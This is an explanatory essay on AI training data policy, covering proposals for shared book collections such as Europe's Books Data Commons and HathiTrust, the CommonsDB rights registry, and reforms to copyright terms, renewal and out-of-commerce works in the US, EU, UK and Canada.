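In February 2024, Creative Commons, the European policy group Open Future and the consultancy Proteus Strategies held workshops on a shared collection of digitised books for AI training. The workshops led to *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training*, in which Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues (2024) describe a "commons" as a resource that saves each developer from acquiring, scanning and formatting its own books. They do not assume that it would be free or open to everyone.

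Tarkowski and colleagues compare two possible collections of books for AI training. One limited to public-domain and openly licensed books would be cheap and fairly safe legally, but it would leave out most books ever published. One that also included copyrighted books would be far more varied, but it would depend on fair use or on exceptions such as the EU's for text and data mining. They warn that damages in the US could reach billions of dollars if a court rejected the fair use defence.

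HathiTrust's research centre shows how the broader version might work. When the paper came out, the centre covered more than 18 million books, about 58% of them under copyright. Researchers analyse the books in a "data capsule", a virtual computer on the centre's servers that limits what they can take out. An appeals court gave weight to HathiTrust's security when it found the library's copying to be fair use. A historian can use the centre to trace when people began to write about a "war on drugs", but its tools do not allow AI training. A trained model could also carry memorised passages out of the capsule, which would make it harder to inspect than a table of word counts.

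Modern e-books would be a difficult source for such a collection. Publishers usually sell them with digital locks, which US law generally forbids breaking even for a lawful use, and many sales contracts prohibit data mining. The organisers would therefore have to scan paper copies or make agreements with publishers.

Tarkowski and colleagues left several questions open:

- **Who would run it?** They named no operator. Whoever built the collection could make the decisions, or users and other affected groups could share them through an advisory body.
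- **Who could use it, and would they pay?** The operator could admit everyone or only approved users. It might charge large companies more than small ones, or ask them to contribute to a fund for writers.
- **Could authors withdraw their books?** This might cost a language model little, because most copyrighted books are out of print and nobody actively manages the rights. But an author and a publisher could disagree, and an anthology might have dozens of owners.

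### Europe's plan for a shared collection

The Common Pile and Harvard's Institutional Books have since put parts of the public-domain version into practice. Open Future has also developed a larger European plan. Its *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025) traces the plan to the 2024 workshops and to ILP Lab's *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain* (2024), a report on Google's contracts.

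Google scanned about 4.5 million volumes for European libraries and gave each library a copy of its own books. In return, most of the libraries apparently agreed not to release the files in bulk for 15 years. A 2019 EU directive generally limits such exclusive deals to ten years. The difference matters because Google did most of the scanning between about 2008 and 2016.

Open Future's *European Books Data Commons feasibility study* (2026), written for the Dutch national library and the digital heritage platform Europeana, estimates how many volumes libraries could contribute under a ten-year limit. The token figures in the table assume that the volumes are as long as Harvard's.

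| Source | Volumes (millions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google scans that a ten-year limit would release | at least 2 | at least 0.4 |
| Google scans already free of restrictions | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Books that libraries scanned without Google | 1–2 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Total | 3.5–5.5 | 0.8–1.2 |

Open Future expects Google to offer the shorter limit to all its partner libraries. It is planning a system for up to three million volumes. Developers would gain fewer new books than the totals, because Common Corpus already contains many from European libraries.

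The plan would improve coverage of languages more than subjects. The study cites an Anthropic strategy document from October 2024, made public in the *Bartz* case, that ranks books as the most valuable kind of written training data. About 90% of the books the company was buying in bulk were English-language fiction, so Open Future concludes that developers will need libraries for other languages. This is reasonable, but a company that wants modern Dutch books may not want Dutch books from 1880. Open Future accepts that older language can make a model perform worse.

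As the Talkie experiments suggest, libraries could make their existing scans more useful by processing them again with newer OCR software. Open Future puts the price of good new OCR at about €0.002 a page. At Harvard's average length:

3 million volumes × 367 pages × €0.002 = €2.2 million

This is near the top of the study's range of €241,000 to €2.36 million, which depends on the choice of software and chips.

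Some of the libraries wanted to charge for their books or restrict commercial use, while others would take part only if everyone could use the public-domain texts without conditions. Open Future recommends starting with the libraries that accept unrestricted use, and adding controlled access later only if others promise substantial collections. The contributing libraries would govern the project, and Europeana would probably operate it. An open release would also remove the current contractual doubts about many scans, although someone would still have to check each book's copyright.

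The European collection is still a plan. Open Future planned to finish a pilot with 50,000 books by the end of 2026, at a cost of about €75,000, and to publish the first full datasets in mid-2027.

### HathiTrust's noncommercial service

American libraries are planning a broader collection with more restricted access. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) reports on more than a year of planning with researchers, librarians, authors and publishers. These participants asked for a service for academic and nonprofit researchers, and the report suggests HathiTrust as its host.

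HathiTrust has since received the $5 million grant described earlier from the Mellon Foundation, a charity. *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026) includes an announcement that the project will seek lawful access to copyrighted books as well as old ones, which could give a university modern text on subjects that open datasets lack.

That university would still depend on fair use for the copyrighted books, so the service would reduce legal uncertainty less than a public-domain collection would. The university's noncommercial purpose should help, since Ross lost largely because it was building a competitor to Westlaw. A start-up that wants to sell its model would get no training data from the service.

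### CommonsDB: a registry of rights statements

CommonsDB addresses the loss of licence labels when people copy files. The EU-funded pilot ran from February 2025 to July 2026 and built a public registry of works that are in the public domain or openly licensed. The registry stores information about the works but not the works themselves. Common Crawl's report on the project's final conference in September 2026, *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, gives a final count of almost 6.5 million works, against a target of five million.

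The number of distinct works may be lower than the number of statements. Keller, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) explain in *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1* that each statement applies to a particular digital file, so two scans of the same engraving could count twice. The project started with images, and Wikimedia Commons alone had more than 117 million files at the time.

The registry connects a file to a rights statement in four steps:

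1. A museum or other supplier runs software that calculates an International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a kind of fingerprint, from the contents of the file.
2. The supplier adds a link to the work and one of four rights statements: CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA or the Public Domain Mark, a label for works whose copyright has expired or never existed.
3. The supplier signs the entry with a digital key tied to its verified identity, and an outside service adds the time.
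4. A developer calculates the code for its own copy of the file and searches the registry for the same code or a similar one.

One part of the code shows whether two files are identical. Other parts change only slightly when someone resizes a picture or saves it in another format, so a search can still find the original entry even if the file has no label. But the code cannot show that two different photographs are of the same painting, and an edited version with new copyrighted material could have a similar code.

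The signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. If Wikimedia Sverige, the Swedish Wikimedia organisation and one of the first suppliers, registered a photograph that a volunteer had wrongly uploaded as CC0, the entry would have a genuine signature even though the licence was false.

*CommonsDB Feasibility Study* (McCarthy and Keller, 2026) describes a registry designed to detect conflicting statements and alert the suppliers, who are responsible for correcting their own records. No central body decides who is right. A false statement that no other supplier contradicts could stay in the registry indefinitely.

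A correction would also come too late for a developer that had already trained on the file. The developer could show the signed and dated entry as evidence of good faith, which might reduce damages in the US. But correcting a record does not cover legal costs, whereas Norway's newspaper agreement requires Kopinor to cover most claims from copyright owners.

Copyright terms also differ between countries, so a developer needs to know why a supplier considers a work public domain. CommonsDB records the reason where it is available. Keller and colleagues say that Wikimedia Commons keeps this information but that Europeana generally does not.

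CommonsDB reduces legal uncertainty without adding any new works, and it currently helps image developers more than text developers. Open Future, which led the project, says in *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026) that building the registry was easier than deciding who should run it. According to its *Publications*, Open Future proposed a network of certified registries in October 2026. This would prevent one organisation from controlling all rights information, but someone would still have to certify and fund the registries.

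### Publishing more government data

Governments could also release more of their own collections. In March 2025, Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want to share their work widely, submitted recommendations for the White House's AI plan. It mainly wanted the government to support fair use, but also asked for better public data.

One suggestion was to prepare more of the Library of Congress's collections for AI training. The library adds more than 10,000 items a day, including books, maps, films and sound recordings, but much of this material is under copyright. Authors Alliance suggests that the government could provide datasets for AI even where copyright might prevent other uses. Developers would then have to rely on fair use or a new copyright exception.

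It also proposes giving developers access to federally funded research. This would improve coverage of science and medicine. But researchers with federal grants, unlike federal employees, usually keep the copyright in their papers, so the government would have to require open licences to make these papers open data.

One proposal is to pay people to create what existing data lacks, through projects such as oral histories and documentary photography. The government could settle the rights before the work began, and interviews would supply some of the everyday speech missing from open datasets. But such projects could not replace modern journalism. The newspapers that helped Norway's Mímir models contained nine billion words, and recording that much speech at 150 words a minute would take a million hours. The projects could still fill narrow gaps, such as a shortage of data in a regional dialect.

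Current US programmes focus more on science than on general writing. Authors Alliance recommended extending the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing power and data. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, uses federal scientific datasets to build AI for research. Measurements and simulations can improve a model of materials or weather, but they add little to an AI assistant's knowledge of ordinary life.

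In the UK, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended releasing at least five valuable public datasets. It also proposed a collection of copyright-cleared British media that developers abroad could license. The media collection could improve coverage and reduce legal risk, but it would not add to the public domain.

The European Commission wants to make 30 million cultural heritage objects available for AI, according to Open Future's feasibility study. That number is a poor measure of the amount of text, because a postcard and an encyclopedia could each count as one object. Open Future argues that Europe still lacks the systems needed to deliver books.

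### Who pays and who benefits

Tarkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that Google spent $400 million scanning its first 25 million books, or about $16 each. The European plan is much cheaper because the libraries already have the scans. Open Future expects it to cost less than €1 million a year once it is running, not counting the initial OCR work.

Even that modest sum has no secure source. Open Future suggests paying for staff and storage with membership fees and sponsorship. It hopes that the EU's AI factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, will process the scans in return for access to the data. This exchange is odd because the first datasets would be free to everyone anyway.

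COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, objects that heritage institutions and volunteer projects face rising costs while commercial AI developers give them little or nothing in return. Some of these costs come from handling the traffic from AI companies' crawlers. A bulk download could reduce that traffic, but only if the companies use it instead of scraping. Libraries could also copy Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges heavy users for a fast and reliable service while Wikipedia's text remains free. This would raise money without putting new restrictions on public-domain books.

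Private funding can bring restrictions. Google's exclusive terms show the risk of the partnerships that Lundblad recommends, though many of the books might still be unscanned without Google's money. Open Future proposes accepting help from companies but refusing any new exclusive rights or dependence on their systems. Charitable funding can also be restrictive, as with HathiTrust's grant for noncommercial services.

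Another objection is that an open collection would mostly benefit the largest AI companies, which have the computing power to use it best. Tarkowski and colleagues accept that this could happen. But these companies need the collection least, because they can afford to buy and scan books themselves. Restricting access to public-domain books would therefore harm start-ups and universities more than the companies the restrictions were meant to control. Governments that want large developers to contribute could charge them for selling AI services and use the money to support libraries, while leaving the books free for everyone.

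## Proposals to shorten copyright or restore registration

Better scans and rights records help developers use works already in the public domain, but few of those works are recent. Lawmakers would have to change copyright law to make newer works free to use. Reformers have proposed shorter terms, compulsory renewal, and special rules for works that nobody sells or whose owners nobody can find. Most of these proposals predate the dispute over AI training.

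### What a 56-year limit would free

Under the Copyright Act of 1909, US copyright lasted 28 years and the owner could renew it for 28 more. Congress has since raised the maximum for works of that era to 95 years, so only works published through 1930 were in the public domain at the start of 2026. Under the old 56-year maximum, works published through 1969 would have been in the public domain by then.

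Duke University's Center for the Study of the Public Domain made the same comparison in 2020, when works from 1963 would have become free.

The extra 39 years of text would include *Slaughterhouse-Five* and newspaper reports of the Moon landing. If Norway's experiment is a guide, the newspapers would be the most useful part. But the text would still end before personal computers, HIV and the web.

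A renewal requirement would free much newer books than a 56-year limit would. The New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) counts about 642,000 US books registered in that period, or roughly 15,000 a year, and estimates that owners renewed 25% of them. The unrenewed books from before 1964 are already in the public domain, so a 56-year limit would add only the renewed books from 1931 to 1963 and all the books from 1964 to 1969. If Congress kept the 95-year maximum but ended each book's copyright after 28 years unless the owner renewed it, most books published up to 1997 would be in the public domain.

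The table's figures are based on the assumptions that publishers kept registering 15,000 books a year, that owners would renew a quarter of them, and that the books are as long on average as Harvard's.

| Rule for existing US books | Newly free books | Newest books | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56-year maximum | 210,000 | 1969 | 47 |
| Renewal after 28 years, 95-year maximum | 380,000 | 1997 | 85 |
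| Renewal after 28 years, 56-year maximum | 530,000 | 1997 | 117 |

These figures understate the effect of renewal, because American publishers issued far more titles in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1940s. Assuming 45,000 books a year from 1970, a renewal rule alone would free about a million books, nearly five times as many as the shorter maximum term. Those books would contain only about 220 billion tokens, roughly as many as the Harvard collection, but they would be valuable for their modern language and subjects.

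### How many owners would renew

Estimates of past copyright renewal rates vary widely. William Patry, a copyright lawyer who worked for Google, gives rates of 7% for books, 48% for music and 74% for films in a passage of *How to Fix Copyright* that A Working Library quotes. He concludes that books should have shorter terms than films.

The 7% figure comes from a 1961 Copyright Office study by Barbara Ringer, and it is too low. Carlstone et al., in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*, found that Ringer's category also included pamphlets, newspaper articles and tobacco advertisements. Nearly half of the 1,038 entries they sampled from the volume listing most of this material were advertisements or product manuals. They put the renewal rate for actual books at 26% to 33%.

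They also cite a rate of 51% for books that HathiTrust has reviewed. This rate probably differs because university libraries bought the more important titles. It is more relevant to a developer relying on library scans, and using it would reduce the 380,000 books in the table to about 250,000.

Renewal rates are likely to fall as works age. Before Congress extended copyright from 75 to 95 years in 1998, it considered making owners pay for the extra 20 years. Authors Alliance's *The Value of Public Domain Day* (2026) uses a Congressional Research Service report to estimate that, with a $100 fee, owners would have renewed about 750 books, films and pieces of music a year, or 5% of those eligible. The eligible works were the more valuable ones, since their owners had already renewed them once.

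AI may have made these rates out of date. An owner who hopes for a payment like the $3,000 per book in Anthropic's settlement has a good reason to spend $100 on renewal, and a large publisher could renew its whole catalogue automatically. The works most likely to lapse would be those whose owners had died, closed down or forgotten them.

### Proposals for shorter terms and renewal

In 2003 Representative Zoe Lofgren of California introduced a bill that would have charged owners $1 to keep a US work under copyright 50 years after publication, and another $1 every ten years after that. If nobody paid, the work would have entered the public domain. Congress never passed the bill. In 2022 Senator Josh Hawley proposed limiting copyright to 56 years. For existing works, the limit would have applied only to those owned by very large entertainment companies. Hawley's target was Disney, and neither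 bill was written with AI in mind.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Reform* (2016) proposed a searchable database of current and past copyright owners, and pilot projects to encourage registration. These measures would make it easier to check the copyright status of old books or ask for a licence, but they would not put any work in the public domain.

Law professor Wu's proposal would come closer to what AI developers need, although it was not about AI either. *Copyright Reform* (Wu, 2020) suggests a 20-year term against free uses and a 100-year term against commercial ones. The 20-year term is loosely based on economist Rufus Pollock's estimate that the best term for books and recordings is about 15 years. Wu would also let other publishers reissue a work for a set fee once it had been unavailable for a year.

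Under Wu's plan, a university could train on anything published up to 2005 and give the model away. The plan's effect on a company selling chatbot subscriptions is harder to predict. Wu defines a commercial use as one that charges people for a work's content, and would let a shop print a free book and charge for the paper and ink. An AI company could similarly argue that its customers pay for computing. Authors would answer that the content makes the computing worth buying.

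Lundblad had AI in mind when calling for radically shorter copyright terms. But governments considering AI and copyright mostly discuss licences and exceptions. None of the main options in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* would change how long copyright lasts.

### What the treaties allow

The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with more than 180 members, requires countries to protect most foreign works for at least the author's life plus 50 years. It also forbids making this protection depend on formalities such as registration or renewal. World Trade Organization rules include both requirements, so a country that breaks them risks trade sanctions.

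A 56-year limit on all works would therefore violate the treaty. If a British novelist published a book in 1969 and died in 2010, other members must protect the book until the end of 2060. Many trade agreements require longer terms. The US, Canada and Mexico have promised each other terms of life plus 70 years, and the UK made the same promise to the EU after leaving it.

The Berne Convention lets each country treat its own works as it likes, so Congress could require renewal for American books without violating it. Lofgren's bill covered only US works for this reason. US law already makes a similar distinction, since owners of US works generally have to register them before suing for infringement and owners of foreign works do not.

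Shortening US copyright or restoring registration would cost American publishers money abroad as well as at home. Most EU countries follow the US term for American books, so an owner who missed a US filing deadline could lose copyright in France too. AI developers would also have to work out which books count as American.

A country could also attach conditions to the years beyond Berne's minimum. In 2013 Maria Pallante, then head of the US Copyright Office, suggested that owners should have to register to keep the last 20 years of a copyright. A Canadian parliamentary committee recommended something similar in 2019, when Canada was preparing to move from life plus 50 years to life plus 70. Canada extended the term at the end of 2022 without requiring registration.

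During Canada's consultation, Fauteux, Selman and deWaard (2021) argued for returning rights to creators in *A User-Centric Case for Rights Reversions and Other Mitigations*. In another submission to the Canadian government, Boyko proposed letting authors take their rights back after ten years if a work was out of commerce, for example if it had sold fewer than 50 copies in five years. Returning rights to authors fits the treaties because it changes only who owns the copyright, so a work would become free to use only if the author then chose to release it.

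Limiting damages could help developers who worry mainly about lawsuits almost as much as shortening copyright terms. The treaties do not require statutory damages, and the US already denies them to owners who register too late. Congress could also require owners to register again every 28 years to remain eligible for statutory damages. A developer that trained on a novel whose owner had not done so would then owe only the owner's actual losses.

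The Open Rights Group's *Copyright Extension* mentions a related 2006 bill on orphan works by Lamar Smith, a member of Congress from Texas. It would have limited what a copyright owner could recover from someone who used a work after a diligent search failed to find the owner. The bill did not pass, and it would suit a documentary maker better than an AI developer. If each search cost $20, checking a million books would cost $20 million, and nobody could search for the owners of billions of web pages.

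### Whether owners could demand compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, but the Supreme Court has not decided how this applies to a shortened copyright. *Perpetual Copyright and Constitutional Property* (Deazley and McCarthy, 2018) examines the property question for copyrights that had no end date. In the UK, some old unpublished works stay under copyright until the end of 2039, however long ago their authors died. The government consulted in 2014 on ending these copyrights early, but left the date unchanged.

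A renewal requirement would be easier to defend than a direct cut to the copyright term. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law under which unused mineral rights lapsed unless their owners filed a claim. The owners had two years to act, and the Court held that those who did nothing had lost their rights through their own neglect. Congress could give copyright owners a similar notice period.

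It could also avoid the problem by applying new rules only to future works. But if a 28-year renewal requirement began with books published in 2027, the first unrenewed ones would not enter the public domain until 2056.

### Europe's rules for out-of-commerce works

The EU has tried to open up out-of-print works without ending their copyright. Its 2012 directive on orphan works required libraries to search for each owner, and after 13 years they had registered only 7,090 works. The 2019 copyright directive added a broader system for works that are not on sale, whether or not anyone knows who owns them:

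1. A library that wants to put such works online for noncommercial use asks a collective management organisation, a body like Norway's Kopinor, for a licence. The licence also covers owners who never joined.
2. If no organisation is sufficiently representative of the owners, the library can rely on an exception and needs no licence.
3. The library lists the works in an EU register at least six months before it puts them online. Owners can opt out at any time.

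Dreyling (2026), in *Barriers to licensing out-of-commerce works under Article 8*, reports that the register held 2.72 million works by April 2026. That is far more than under the orphan works scheme, but Zeinstra (2025), in *The failure of Article 8 DSM*, found that Slovakia and the Czech Republic supplied about 70% of the works and the Netherlands another 22%, mostly because their libraries had already been working with the licensing organisations.

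Elsewhere, libraries have struggled to get licences. German negotiators took four years to agree terms for written works, and the fees reach €50 for a book from the late 1980s. Licensing 100,000 such books would cost €5 million. A Swedish organisation refused to offer a licence, and the library that asked could not safely use the exception either, because the organisation exists. COMMUNIA's *The Post DSM Copyright Report* (2026) finds that countries also differ in how they decide whether an organisation is representative. In Slovenia no organisation represents literary works, so the national library uses the exception after checking each title carefully.

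Zeinstra wants the exception to apply unless a library can reasonably get a licence. Zeinstra notes that only 320 owners had opted out when the register held 2.4 million works, and infers that owners are not concerned about these works. But many owners may not know the register exists, so the low number is better evidence that the works earn little than that their owners approve.

The main question for AI developers is whether they may train on these works once they are online. Some recent licences require libraries to opt the works out of commercial text and data mining. Dreyling doubts that the organisations have the authority to do this for people they do not represent. Copyright owners cannot block mining for scientific research, so a university could probably still train on the works.

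In its 2026 survey on the directive, the European Commission asks whether out-of-commerce works should be available for AI training. Wolters Kluwer's *Europe’s next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* interprets this question as a sign that the Commission might restrict such use. The Commission may propose legislation in 2027, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*.

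The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, wants out-of-print works to stay available for AI training. Its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) argues that training cannot take sales from a book that nobody sells. But a developer's willingness to pay for an out-of-print book would create a market for it. ITIF accepts a version of this point, conceding that licensing deals show curated content has real value that developers can otherwise take for free.

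Even if the EU agrees with ITIF, the works will remain under copyright. A European developer would rely on an exception, and an American developer would still have to rely on fair use.

### Authors' and publishers' case for long terms

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a musician told Canadian MPs that a longer copyright term would make an existing catalogue more valuable. The musician wanted enough "mailbox money" to stop touring constantly. Publishers can make a similar argument about old titles that sell steadily and help pay for risky new ones.

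Distant income does little to encourage new writing. If a book earns the same amount every year and investors expect a 5% return, the first 56 years of income are worth about 94% as much today as 95 years of it. Most books earn nearly all their money early, so the real difference would usually be smaller. Publishers have not always wanted longer terms. A former member of the Publishers' Association council wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that publishers were, if anything, against the UK's move from 50 to 70 years, which harmonised its law with the rest of the EU.

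The calculation does not help the owner of a 1969 book that still sells, who would lose income now. AI strengthens that owner's complaint. Many creators already say that AI companies use their work without paying, and Addleshaw Goddard describes a January 2026 report with evidence from more than 10,000 of them. Shorter terms would make much of that use legal just as old works were gaining a new source of income. Wu's longer commercial term is meant to address this objection, but it does so only if selling access to a model counts as commercial use.

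### Proposals to lengthen protection

Some current proposals would lengthen copyright. Wikipedia's *2026 in public domain* lists New Zealand among the countries with terms of life plus 50 years, but New Zealand has agreed with the EU to add 20 years by 2028. *The Lord of the Rings* has been in the public domain there since 2024, but it remains under copyright in the UK until the end of 2043.

In the UK, Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former adviser to prime minister Rishi Sunak, suggested in 2026 that famous works should keep earning royalties for the arts after their copyright would normally expire. The idea began with the composers Ralph Vaughan Williams and Benjamin Britten, and could extend to J. R. R. Tolkien, Ian Fleming and Agatha Christie. The Common Reader opposes the plan because future publishers, film-makers and orchestras would have to pay for it, and says that Njoku-Goodwin sits on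 the board of the charity that receives Britten's royalties.

The precedent is *Peter Pan*, whose UK copyright expired at the end of 1987, but Parliament gave a children's hospital in London a permanent right to royalties from it. Charalambous and Thomas (2026) explain in *Will the UK tinker with CDPA 1998* that this right covers performing the play, publishing it commercially and communicating it to the public. It does not list copying for training. If Parliament used the same wording for Tolkien, a developer could probably train on the novels from 2044 without paying, but might owe royalties if its model reproduced long passages. A full copyright extension would keep the novels out of the public domain.

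Charalambous and Thomas think either version is unlikely. The government has not adopted the idea, broadcasters and production companies would lobby against it, and a right that works for one play would be much harder to administer for many authors' entire output.

### Whether policy should rely on public-domain data

Lawmakers could also leave copyright as it is and expect developers to manage with works already in the public domain. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, warns against this in *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI*. It welcomes Common Corpus as a way to do research without an immediate risk of lawsuits, but fears that such datasets will encourage lawmakers to expand copyright. It argues that start-ups and universities limited to the public domain could never catch up with large companies, which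 have been collecting data for decades and can afford licences and court cases.

A rule that confined everyone to public-domain data would hurt the largest companies too. A rule that also allowed licensed data would be more likely to favour them, because only rich developers could buy much of it. Times Higher Education's *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy* reports that an Indian government working paper found that voluntary licensing favours the richest incumbents.

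Good open datasets could also weaken the fair use defence. Ross lost partly because it could have written its questions without Westlaw's headnotes. A publisher suing an AI company could point to the Comma models and argue that the company did not need the publisher's books either. The company would then have to explain what its model gained from the books, which might also help the publisher show what they were worth.

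Supporters of consent-based training can reply that developers can license newer works as well as using old books, in a market that the Copyright Alliance (2025) calls robust and growing. For smaller developers, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) suggests licences that take a share of revenue instead of a large upfront payment. Start-ups can also build on publicly funded models, such as those that Norway's National Library trained on licensed newspapers.

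They can also question why authors should pay for competition between AI companies. Fair use saves a start-up some licence fees, but it saves Google and OpenAI far more, and the start-up still lacks their computing power. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, ask whether creators will share in the value of systems that may produce cheap substitutes for their work. A government that wants more competition could subsidise computing or use public money to license a shared dataset.

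Negotiating licences with owners works well for books and newspapers, whose owners are often easy to find. It works much less well for blogs and forums, where a developer would need millions of agreements and most owners have never offered a licence. A study for the European Parliament (2025) favours a statutory licence, under which a public authority would set the royalty and every developer could use the works. Start-ups would get the same access as Google, but owners could no longer refuse permission.
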